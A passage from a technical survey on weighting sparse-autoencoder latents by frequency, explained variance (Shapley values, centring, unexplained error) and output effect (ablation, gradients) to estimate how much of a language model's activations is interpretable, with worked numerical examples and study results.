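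Some of the remaining latents may be hard to explain because they mix several real signals. Suppose the model carries two signals, z₁ and z₂, along perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length one. A dictionary can reconstruct them exactly from two other directions:

z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ = [(z₁ + z₂)/√2] × [(u₁ + u₂)/√2] + [(z₁ − z₂)/√2] × [(u₁ − u₂)/√2]

If usually only one of the signals is present on a token, the true directions need one active latent and the mixed ones need two, so a sparsity penalty favours the true ones. If both signals are present on nearly every token, either choice needs two active latents and L0 is the same for both. Dense latents can therefore span the right subspace without matching the true directions. Sun and colleagues suggest that latents tracking both sentences and paragraphs, which are hard to tell apart, may be an example.

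That would also explain why dense latents from different training runs span the same subspace but point in different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern across 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. Latents that almost never reappeared in other runs still lay in a subspace that did. But these unstable latents were mostly rare, firing on an average of 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones. Something other than density must therefore make them unstable, so the study shows only that dictionaries can recover the same subspace without learning the same directions within it.

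### What a low score means for a dense latent

Interpretability scores based only on the texts where a latent fires are poorly suited to several of these classes. An alphabet latent for R fires when the next token is likely to begin with R, which may be hard to see from the tokens it fires on. The seven dense alphabet latents that Sun and colleagues list fire on about 14% of tokens on average. If the other 14 alphabet latents are similar, all 21 add about 3 to L0, which is 5% of all firings in a dictionary with an L0 of 60. A scorer could count these latents as uninterpretable even though their effect on the output is obvious.

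When Sun and colleagues had a language model explain a context-binding latent using examples from a single text, it gave specific explanations, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. Its explanations were vague when the examples came from different texts, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Such a latent would probably get low scores on standard measures, because they use passages from across the corpus.

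Errors of this kind can change a weighted share considerably. In the invented dictionary from the section on weights, 30 of the 40 dense latents were uninterpretable, and the frequency-weighted share was 49.1%. If 15 of those 30 had a clear role that the scorer missed, the corrected share would be 66.3%. A low weighted share can therefore reflect the scoring method as well as the dictionary.

An evaluator can know what a latent does to the output, such as promoting tokens beginning with R, without knowing what in the text activates it. Counting a latent as interpretable if either its effect or its activations can be explained would raise the weighted share partly by lowering the standard, so evaluators should report the two scores separately.

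Automated labels can also make dense latents look more interpretable than they are. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists a latent in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B that fires on 96.67% of tokens but is labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". The label may fit the latent's strongest activations, but it can't describe most of its firings. If an evaluator accepted the label, this latent would add 0.97 to the average number of interpretable latents active on a token.

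## Weighting by how much activation variance a latent explains

A variance weight measures how much of the activation vector a latent accounts for, so unlike firing frequency, it depends on how strongly the latent fires. Squared activation, used in the invented dictionary, roughly approximates this weight. A more exact version has to divide credit between latents whose contributions overlap, and there are several reasonable ways to do this.

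### Dividing the credit between overlapping latents

On a given token, latent i contributes cᵢ = aᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. Suppose for simplicity that the average activation x̄ and the fixed vector b are both zero, so that x̂ is just the sum of these contributions. Its squared length is

‖x̂‖² = Σᵢ ‖cᵢ‖² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢ·cⱼ

If all the active decoder directions are at right angles to each other, the last term is zero and each latent's share is its own squared length. But a dictionary usually has far more latents than the activation vector has coordinates, so many of the directions must overlap.

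Take two latents whose directions have length one and a cosine of 0.8. Both are active at 1, and together they reconstruct x exactly. The squared length to explain is

‖x‖² = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6

The separate squared lengths sum to only 2. The other 1.6 comes from the overlap and belongs to neither latent alone.

Removing either latent from the full reconstruction raises the squared error from 0 to 1. With an empty reconstruction, the squared error is 3.6, and adding either latent reduces it by 2.6, to 1. The same latent therefore accounts for 28% of the total if the other one is already in the reconstruction, and 72% if it is not.

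The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a latent's gain over every order in which the latents could be added. Here each latent comes first in one order and second in the other, so it gets (2.6 + 1)/2 = 1.8. The two values sum to 3.6, the total gain from adding both latents.

The general formula takes only a few lines. If the latents already added contribute C in total, adding latent i reduces the squared error by

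‖x − C‖² − ‖x − C − cᵢ‖² = 2x·cᵢ − ‖cᵢ‖² − 2C·cᵢ

Every other latent comes before i in half of all orders, so the average of C is (x̂ − cᵢ)/2. Substituting this gives the Shapley value of latent i:

2x·cᵢ − ‖cᵢ‖² − (x̂ − cᵢ)·cᵢ = 2x·cᵢ − cᵢ·x̂

The latents' Shapley values sum to ‖x‖² − ‖x − x̂‖², which is what the dictionary explains. Shapley values often take a great deal of computation, but these need only two dot products per active latent. A latent's weight is its Shapley value averaged over tokens.

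These ways of measuring a latent's contribution suit different questions:

| Measure | Formula | Each latent in the example | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | ‖cᵢ‖² | 1 | A quick estimate when overlaps are small |
| Cost of removal | ‖cᵢ‖² + 2cᵢ·(x − x̂) | 1 | Finding latents the dictionary could do without |
| Gain on its own | 2x·cᵢ − ‖cᵢ‖² | 2.6 | Measuring what one latent recovers without the others |
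| Shapley value | 2x·cᵢ − cᵢ·x̂ | 1.8 | Dividing the total, as a weighted share requires |

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses squared lengths on artificial activations built from known features. For each feature, it counts how many latents provide 90% of the summed squared lengths within that feature's subspace. The simplest measure is a sensible choice here because the count only has to show how many latents each feature is split across.

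The choice matters more for an interpretable share. Suppose that only one of the two latents in the example is interpretable. Each latent explains 72% of the squared length on its own, so the interpretable latent's 72% doesn't mean that it explains more than the uninterpretable one. The Shapley split gives each of them 50%.

Small overlaps can matter too if most of them have the same sign. Suppose that 50 active latents each contribute a vector of length 1, and every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.02. The squared lengths sum to 50, and the overlaps add 50 × 49 × 0.02 = 49, almost doubling the total. In a real dictionary, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so an evaluator has to measure their net effect.

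Shapley values can also be negative. Suppose one latent contributes 3 along some direction, another contributes 1 in the opposite direction, and x has length 2. Their Shapley values are 6 and −2. If only the first is interpretable, the interpretable share is 6/4, or 150%. Real latents can make a reconstruction worse in a similar way. When Gao and colleagues let a TopK dictionary use more latents per token than in training, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially. Averaging over tokens should remove many negative values, but an evaluator should check how many remain before reading the result as a percentage.

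### Centring and the choice of formula

Variance measures spread around the average, and the average activation in real models is not zero, so the evaluator has to subtract the average from x and from each latent's contribution. This step, called centring, mostly affects dense latents. A latent that fires at strength 1 on a fraction p of tokens has an average squared activation of p but a variance of p(1 − p). The two are practically the same when p = 0.0005, but they are 0.967 and 0.032 for a latent that fires on 96.67% of tokens, like the one with the climate change label.

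If latents in the invented dictionary always fire at the same strength within each group, centring reduces the total for the dense group C from 48 to 33.6 and raises the interpretable share from 35.1% to 38.1%. Centring seems right for a measure of what distinguishes one token from another, because the fixed vector b could supply any constant part.

Subtracting the mean also affects the variance explained by a whole method. Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, tested a simple alternative to SAEs on Pythia 70M, which used k-means to group activations into 4,096 clusters and reconstructed each activation as the centre of its cluster. Heimersheim at first forgot to subtract the mean. Correcting this lowered the variance explained from 80% to 72% at layer 4, and from 89% to 86% at layer 3.

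A second difference caused more trouble. The standard formula for variance explained divides the total error by the total variance, but another common version calculates a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios:

1 − E[‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²]

Suppose one token has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The standard formula gives 1 − 10.5/101, or 90% explained. The per-token version gives 70%, because the token near the mean counts as much as the distant one.

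Heimersheim used the standard formula for clustering but compared the results with SAEBench figures based on the per-token version, which made clustering look better than it was. Within a single layer, the two formulas gave roughly proportional amounts of unexplained variance across dictionaries, so either formula can rank that layer's dictionaries. But the ratio varied between layers, so figures from different formulas are not comparable.

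Other versions calculate variance explained separately for each coordinate. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) uses a formula based on squared correlations, which ignores scale. A reconstruction whose deviations from the mean were all half their true size would score as high as a perfect one under this formula, but 75% under the standard one.

Some researchers also rescale the activations first. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation vector to length one before measuring errors, which prevents a few very long vectors from dominating the total. An evaluator calculating a weighted share should compute the weights and the total variance in the same way. Dividing by each token's variance gives less weight to latents active mainly on extreme tokens.

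### When one direction has most of the variance

Some models have massive activations, a few values that are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that these can place up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. All other directions then share only 0.1%, so a dictionary can miss much of the variance there and still explain nearly all of the total. They report one dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

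In such a model, a variance-weighted share would depend almost entirely on the latents that reconstruct this one direction. Those latents differ between training runs because sparsity does not determine a unique way to reconstruct it. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. The weighted share could therefore vary between runs even if most of the dictionary were equally interpretable each time.

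Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on activations with the first principal component removed, then added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in a second run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An evaluator could likewise remove the first component from the weights, report it separately, and calculate the interpretable share for the rest.

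The problem also occurs outside language models. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* found that a few coordinates had most of the variance in the image model FLUX.1. SAEs trained without rescaling the activations reconstructed them adequately, and the live latents seemed interpretable, but fewer than 1,000 latents were live. A high variance-weighted share for such a dictionary might reflect only a small part of what the model represents.

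### The variance that no latent explains

The weighted share as defined so far has only latents in its denominator, so it describes the dictionary. A claim about the model has to include the error term, x − x̂. Shapley weights make this easy because they sum to the variance that the dictionary explains:

interpretable share of the model's variance = S_w × variance explained

If interpretable latents have 80% of the weight and the dictionary explains 65% of the variance in the model's activations, those latents account for 52% of that variance. The main advantage of weighting by variance is that we can correct for the variance the dictionary leaves unexplained, which we can't do with firing frequency.

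The correction can be large, and it depends on the layer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 latents for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, choosing the one with an L0 closest to 100 at each layer. On prompts from their six tasks, which included arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions, the unexplained fraction ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. Even if every latent were interpretable, the interpretable share of the variance could not exceed 94% at layer 0 or 47% at layer 22. (These prompts are much narrower than ordinary text, where the figures could differ.)

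Li and Subramani then added the error term back when they ran the model, so that it gave the same outputs as before. They kept the error fixed while removing latents. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the latents, but it means the model still receives up to half of the variance from an error term that nobody has interpreted.

Even a better dictionary might not make all of the error understandable. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the reconstruction error as they increased the dictionary's size and training compute. The fit was much better with a constant term, which represents error that remains however large the dictionary gets. They suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could be one reason. If so, a share of variance explained below 100% would partly reflect noise, so the rest is better described as unexplained than as uninterpretable.

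A small error term doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features. After corrections, Heimersheim's clustering explained between 72% and 87% of the variance, about as much as some standard SAEs but less than better ones. On a quick look, the clusters seemed to correspond to related words or contexts. If most of them are readable, a method that only sorts tokens into a few thousand groups would score around 80% on interpretable variance. It would still miss how the model combines several concepts on one token, which an SAE is supposed to recover.

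### A small test with name latents in GPT-2

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured how much variance a set of labelled latents explained in GPT-2 Small, using one task and only the last token of each prompt. In the task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" with "Mary". Munigety trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on layer 9 activations from 2,000 such prompts, which combined 16 names with seven places and seven objects.

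For each name, Munigety looked for latents that fired much more strongly when the name was the correct answer than when it was the repeated name. Every name had at least one such latent. Average activations were typically 30 to 52 when the name was the answer and 0 to 7 when it was repeated.

Munigety then reconstructed the activations for 500 new prompts. The 15 most name-selective latents alone explained 30.7% of the variance, and the whole dictionary explained 99.7%. The 30.7% is what the name latents recover on their own, not their Shapley share, so it could include some variance that other latents also explain.

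Keeping the ten largest latents on each prompt explained 84% of the variance, whereas the ten most name-selective latents explained 21.2%. This comparison disadvantages the name latents because the largest latents can change from prompt to prompt, while each name is the answer on only about one prompt in 16. A latent for "Mary" therefore can't explain much variance across the whole set, even if it explains a lot when the answer is "Mary".

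The 30.7% is also not an interpretable share, because many latents could be interpretable without being name-selective. Other latents may have represented the place, the object or the order of the names, but Munigety did not try to interpret them. When Munigety tested names that had not appeared in training, one latent responded most strongly to "Peter" and "Paul" and another to "Lucy" and "Emma". Both might well be interpretable, but neither was among the ten most selective latents. The 99.7% comes from a dictionary trained on a single sentence pattern and would probably be much lower on ordinary text.

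Munigety also tested whether the model used these latents. Removing one latent reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits, from a baseline of about 3.8, on the prompts where that name was the answer. With all 15 removed, the model was still correct on 98.4% of prompts.

Munigety takes this as a sign that the model has redundant ways to solve the task. That may be true, but removing 15 latents is a weaker test than it sounds. Each latent matters mainly for its own name, so most of the 15 removals do almost nothing on a given prompt. The share of correct prompts was already 98.4% after removing a single latent, and a preference of 3.7 logits can shrink a good deal before the answer changes.

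Among the ten most selective latents, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects. Munigety measured selectivity as a latent's average activation when its name was the answer, divided by its average when the name was repeated. The latent for "Sid" had a ratio of 321.5 and an effect of 0.34 logits, whereas the one for "Jane" had a ratio of 18.8 and an effect of 1.16. The correlation was −0.56, but with only ten latents the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, and a few extreme ratios strongly influence the estimate. Using ranks instead of raw values gives −0.41. The result is a good reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of importance, but it does not establish that the relationship is negative.

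In a test more relevant to variance weights, Munigety reworded the prompts, for example with "it was Tom who handed a book to". The latents fired almost as strongly, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 on the original wording. But the average effect of removing a latent fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits, and from 0.85 to 0.08 for the "Sid" latent. Weights based on the size of these latents' contributions would have changed much less than the latents' effect on the answer did.

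### Variance that survives translation into text

A natural language autoencoder measures readable variance without a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original vector from this text alone. The variance explained therefore measures how much of the activation the reconstructor can recover from the text.

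The two copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. At this stage they typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learns to use that text better. Afterwards, the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the standard centred formula but scale activations to length one, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for most dictionaries.

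The figure of 60% to 80% can be read as the interpretable share of the variance only if the reconstructor relies on what the text means and the text is true. The figure includes the unexplained variance in its denominator and doesn't require a decision about how to divide credit among latents.

The evidence on the first condition is fairly good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the verbalizer does not seem to encode much information in its exact wording.

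The second condition often fails. The explanations contained many false claims about the text the model had read, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading the explanations for their themes and checking the conclusions with other methods.

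Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a problem with the measure itself. Good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. For example, a library's shelf mark can identify one book among thousands without describing what the book is about.

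Researchers tested this possibility in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder the usual way, starting from Claude's honest descriptions of text passages. They trained another starting from descriptions in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims each autoencoder made about 1,000 new texts.

| | Honest descriptions | False descriptions |
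|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

So the second autoencoder explained almost as much variance as the first, even though its text was almost entirely implausible. Reinforcement learning improved the first autoencoder's reconstructions but made its claims less plausible.

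One possible explanation is that a little accurate information is enough to explain much of the variance. Even when Claude made things up, it almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly. Another autoencoder, trained only on the last paragraph of each description, which concerns the final token, explained 67% of the variance. Another possibility is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what they indicate. The paraphrasing test would not detect this, because a paraphrase of a false claim makes the same claim.

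The experiment used a small model and only 20,000 documents, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often. But that autoencoder also explained less variance, about 61%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it explained less variance than the autoencoders for the two Haiku models but did best on four of five tests of whether the explanations contained known information. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no reason to expect that autoencoders that explain more variance produce truer text.

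Sparse dictionaries have an advantage here because the interpretability score and the variance weight come from separate tests. A latent with a false label can explain a lot of variance and still get a low score, if the scoring method detects that the label is false. If the scores are reliable and the denominator includes the error term, a variance-weighted share can show how much of the activation the interpretable latents reconstruct, but not how much of the model's behaviour depends on them, because later layers may ignore a high-variance direction and rely on a low-variance one.

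## Weighting by a latent's effect on the model's output

An effect weight measures how much removing a latent changes the model's predictions. A latent that later layers don't use gets almost no weight, however much variance it explains. To calculate the weight, the evaluator has to run the rest of the model with and without the latent and choose which change in the output to measure.

### Removing one latent

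On each token, the activation vector is the sum of the fixed vector, the latents' contributions and the error term ε:

x = b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + ε

Ablating latent i means subtracting aᵢdᵢ and keeping everything else, including ε, unchanged. If m is a number calculated from the model's output, the latent's effect is

Δᵢ = m(x − aᵢdᵢ) − m(x)

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this decomposition to measure the effects of latents and error terms in the same way. Dropping ε from only the ablated run would make the loss of ε count as part of every latent's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* avoids this by comparing a reconstruction that includes the latent with one that doesn't. This also isolates the latent, but the model works from inexact activations in both runs.

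One choice for m is the cross-entropy loss. Another is the difference between two logits, which suits a task with one right and one wrong answer. A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution before ablation, p, with the one after it, q:

KL = Σᵥ p(v) ln[p(v)/q(v)]

Suppose the model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and ablating a latent swaps them. The loss rises by 0.41 if the first token comes next and falls by 0.41 if the second does. If the model's probabilities match how often each token really follows, the average rise is 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 0.41, or about 0.08. The KL divergence is about 0.08 whichever token comes next, so it takes less text to get a stable average. It also detects latents that only change the model's confidence, which a test of whether the top prediction changes would miss.

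### Estimating effects with gradients

Exact ablation is slow. With an L0 of 50, a million tokens contain 50 million firings, and each needs its own run. The usual shortcut is a first-order approximation, which multiplies the change in the latent's activation by the gradient of the output:

Δᵢ ≈ −aᵢ × (dᵢ·∇m)

The term dᵢ·∇m is the rate at which m changes as the latent's activation grows. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every active latent.

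Summing the estimates aᵢdᵢ·∇m over all latents and adding ε·∇m for the error term gives exactly (x − b)·∇m. An evaluator can therefore calculate how much of the estimated effect passes through the error term, as with Shapley values for variance. This doesn't hold in general for the absolute values of the effects.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested the approximation on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The gradient predicted the right sign for 91% to 97% of the single-latent ablations that had any effect, depending on the model. The approximation worked less well for large changes, and was badly off for most latents when they added a latent's direction at five times its maximum observed activation. A weight depends on the size of an effect as well as its sign, so an evaluator should still check some latents with real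 ablations.

The approximation fails when the output has stopped responding to the latent. Suppose m rises with a latent's activation up to 2 and then stays flat, and the latent is active at 4. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but removing the latent lowers m by 2. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient at several points between the ablated and the actual activation:

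Δᵢ ≈ −aᵢ × (1/N) Σₖ ∂m/∂aᵢ, evaluated at activation (k/N)aᵢ for k = 0 to N − 1

With ten points, the gradient in the example is 1 at five of them and 0 at the other five. The average is 0.5, and 4 × 0.5 gives the correct drop of 2. Marks and colleagues used ten points because the first-order estimate was too small in the first MLP and in the early residual stream of their model, Pythia 70M. For a single layer, using ten points takes about ten times as many backward passes as the first-order estimate.

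The first-order approximation gives every latent a weight of zero when the effect is measured by KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero. An evaluator who wants KL weights needs integrated gradients or actual ablations.

### Choices that change the weights

Removing a latent can help the model as well as harm it. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and found that ablating one latent raised the probability of the correct answer, "Turkish", from 0.349 to 0.403. If a latent raises the loss by 0.2 on half of its firings and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, its average signed effect is zero, but its average absolute effect is 0.2. Signed weights are suited to studying what helps the model perform well, but absolute weights seem better for studying what it computes, because a latent that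 often changes the prediction is part of the computation whether it helps or harms.

The evaluator has to take absolute values before averaging, because otherwise positive and negative effects cancel. Averaging activations and gradients separately and then multiplying them also gives the wrong result, especially for rare latents. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 10, and the gradient is 0.5 on those tokens but averages only 0.01 over the whole text. The true average effect is 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.05, whereas multiplying the two averages gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

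A latent can also affect predictions at later tokens through attention. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the latents that Guo and colleagues selected had an effect on the answer that a test of only the prompt's last token would miss. Almost none of these latents ever fired on that token. A weight based only on the prediction at the token where a latent fires would therefore leave out part of its effect.

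The choice of text affects these weights even more than it affects firing frequency. Latents for singular and plural nouns may have most of the weight on a grammar task but little on computer code. Many task-based studies narrow the weight further by using pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Instead of setting a latent to zero, the experimenter gives it the value it has on the second prompt. Only latents whose values differ between the two prompts can then have an effect. A latent that signals that a verb comes next may be essential for the task, but it gets a weight of zero if it is equally active on both prompts.

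A latent's effect can be averaged over all tokens or only over those where it fires. The first average equals the second times the latent's firing frequency. In the invented dictionary from the section on weights, averaging over all tokens gave an interpretable share of 65.0%. Averaging only over firings gives the three groups total weights of 27,000, 1,920 and 20, and the share becomes 25,457/28,940, or 88.0%. The average over all tokens describes the model's computation on ordinary text, whereas the average per firing gives more weight to rare latents with large effects, such as those for dangerous subjects.

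The weight also depends on whether the experimenter sets the latent to zero or to its average activation. The two are almost the same for rare latents but can differ greatly for dense ones. Suppose a latent fires at the same strength on 97% of tokens and is zero on the rest. If the effect grows with the square of the change, as KL divergence does for small changes, this latent gets 33 times as much weight with zero ablation as with mean ablation. Most of the extra weight comes from removing a nearly constant quantity that later layers normally receive. Mean ablation is better for measuring how much the latent's variation matters because it excludes the effect of the latent's mean, as centring does for variance.

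### When one latent backs up another

Ablating latents one at a time can hide their importance if one can substitute for another. Suppose a model gives the right answer a logit of 4 if at least one of two latents is active, and 0 if neither is. When both are active, ablating either one leaves the logit at 4, but ablating both lowers it to 0.

If a third latent independently contributes 0.5 logits, the effects measured separately are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the third latent gets all the weight. If the first two latents are interpretable and the third is not, the effect-weighted interpretable share is 0%, although the first two account for 4 of the 4.5 logits.

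The Shapley value avoids this. Whichever of the first two latents is added earlier contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets an average of 2, and the interpretable share is 4/4.5, or 89%. But the simple formula for Shapley values of variance doesn't work here, because the rest of the model is not linear. The evaluator would have to estimate the Shapley values by adding latents in many random orders and running the model each time.

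Integrated gradients also divides the credit correctly if the evaluator scales both latents down from 1 to 0 together. The gradient for each is then 4 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, which again gives each an effect of 2. If the evaluator scales down only the first latent, the second keeps the logit at 4, so the gradient is always zero.

Single-latent ablations can also give latents too much weight, rather than too little, when the model needs both latents at once. Removing either one then eliminates the full 4-logit effect, so the separate effects add up to 8 logits, twice the true total.

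It is hard to say how common backup is in real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that removing nine latents together reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on one classification task from 100% to 18.4%, but this doesn't show how much each latent mattered alone. Tests that remove or keep whole sets of latents don't need to divide the effect among individual latents.

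### Why variance and effect come apart

The effect of a change in the activation vector on the model's output depends on the change's direction as well as its size. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. Moving one unit along the first direction changes the output by 0.01, and moving one unit along the second changes it by 1. The first direction has 99% of the variance in the activations, but it causes a variance of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 in the output, compared with 1 for the second direction, which is only 1% of the output's variance.

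The "Turkish" prompt is a real example. The latent that affected the answer came only 23rd in a ranking based on how latents' activations vary with the model's output across prompts. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd, so the squared length of the change was about 16 times as large, but the answer's probability stayed almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

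Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, split whole activation vectors into parts that later layers pass on more or less strongly. They used the averaged Jacobian, a matrix of the average change in the final layer's activations, on the same and later tokens, for a small change in an earlier layer:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

A singular value decomposition ranks the directions of the earlier layer by how strongly J amplifies them. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates, the 1,536 most amplified directions were called "live" and the other 768 "quiet". A few directions account for most of the amplification.

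They then ran the model with different parts of the activation in place and measured the loss recovered relative to zero ablation. The dictionaries had about 16,000 latents, with up to 40 or 80 active per token:

| What the model receives | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact live part, no quiet part | 95% | 92% |
| Reconstructed live part, no quiet part | 93–94% | 89–90% |
| Reconstructed live part, exact quiet part | 99% | 99% |
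| Reconstruction of the whole activation | 98–99% | 97–98% |

The live reconstructions missed 14% to 21% of the variance in the live part, but with the exact quiet part restored, the model still recovered 99% of the loss. So a reconstruction can miss a good deal of variance, even in the live part, with little effect on the output.

The quiet part still affects the output. Dropping it reduces the recovered loss by 5% to 8%, and for the residual stream a recovery of 95% can still mean a large increase in loss. Some of this effect may come from setting the quiet part to zero instead of to its average. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues also warn that a quiet direction may matter in particular contexts, since J is an average and effects that differ between contexts can cancel. The split shows that later layers respond very unequally to different directions, but not how far an effect-weighted share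 would differ from a variance-weighted one, because that also depends on how much of the variance is quiet.

Training dictionaries for their effect on the model's output gives more direct evidence. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small to preserve the model's output distribution instead of reconstructing the activations. At layer 6, a dictionary trained this way had 27.5 active latents per token and raised the loss by 0.144, while an ordinary dictionary needed 69.4 to get a similar increase of 0.145. The ordinary dictionary must therefore use many of its latents for variation that has little effect on the prediction.

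The output-trained dictionary reconstructed the activations of later layers much worse, so the model may have been reaching the same predictions through different computations. Braun and colleagues reduced this problem by also training a dictionary to match the later layers' activations. This dictionary raised the loss by 0.125 with an average of 36.8 active latents, still far fewer than the ordinary dictionary needed.

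### Whether influential latents are easier to interpret

By the covariance identity, weighting by effect raises the interpretable share only if latents with larger effects tend to be more interpretable. Marks and colleagues compared the two in 2024. They asked people to rate latents and neurons from Pythia 70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Some were random and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effects on one of two tasks:

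| How they chose the units | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Largest effects on subject–verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Largest effects on classifying professions | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The influential latents got higher ratings on both tasks, but the choice of task probably accounts for part of the difference. In the second task, a classifier had to tell from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a nurse, and its training data let it rely on gender. Many of the latents it used detect gendered pronouns or names, which readers can easily recognise. A researcher who starts from a task with an obvious human concept will tend to find latents for that concept. Ratings differed by 19 points between the two tasks, twice the difference between the agreement latents and random ones.

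The raters also saw which output tokens changed most when the experimenters ablated each unit. A latent with a large effect would probably have a clearer list of changed tokens, which could raise its rating even if its activations were no easier to understand. The neurons' ratings hardly rose with influence, so showing the effects was not enough to make every influential unit look interpretable. The raters, described in the study as crowdworkers, were machine-learning researchers from a Slack channel, and other people might have given different ratings.

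These ratings are encouraging for the two tasks, but they can't be turned into an effect-weighted share because they cover only the top 30 latents on each list and leave out the many smaller effects below them.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected latents without looking at any text. They compared each latent's decoder direction with the unembedding matrix to find the tokens it promotes. They called a latent semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few of them. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 passed this test.

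To test whether these semantic latents affected the model's output, they ablated 100 per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most. They paired each one with a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. Depending on the layer, the median change in the associated token's logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. But this measure favours latents that mainly affect a single token. A latent that shifts thousands of logits slightly, or acts mainly through later layers, could affect the output just as much and still score low.

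Liu and Deng found a different pattern for effects on attention. They estimated from the weights how strongly each latent's direction would influence where the next layer's attention heads attend. In Gemma 2, the latents with the strongest influence were disproportionately non-semantic, whereas in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, semantic latents could have more influence. So the relation between interpretability and effect can be positive or negative, depending on the kind of effect, the model and the layer. In Munigety's small sample of name latents, the more selective ones tended to matter less, which is another reason not to assume that the relation is positive.

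### Interpretability and steering across dictionaries

Another way to measure a latent's effect is to amplify it. In steering, an experimenter adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations as the model generates text, so that the text reflects the latent's concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests whether more interpretable dictionaries are better for steering by comparing the mean interpretability scores of 90 dictionaries with their steering scores. The steering scores are based on a language model's judgments of whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

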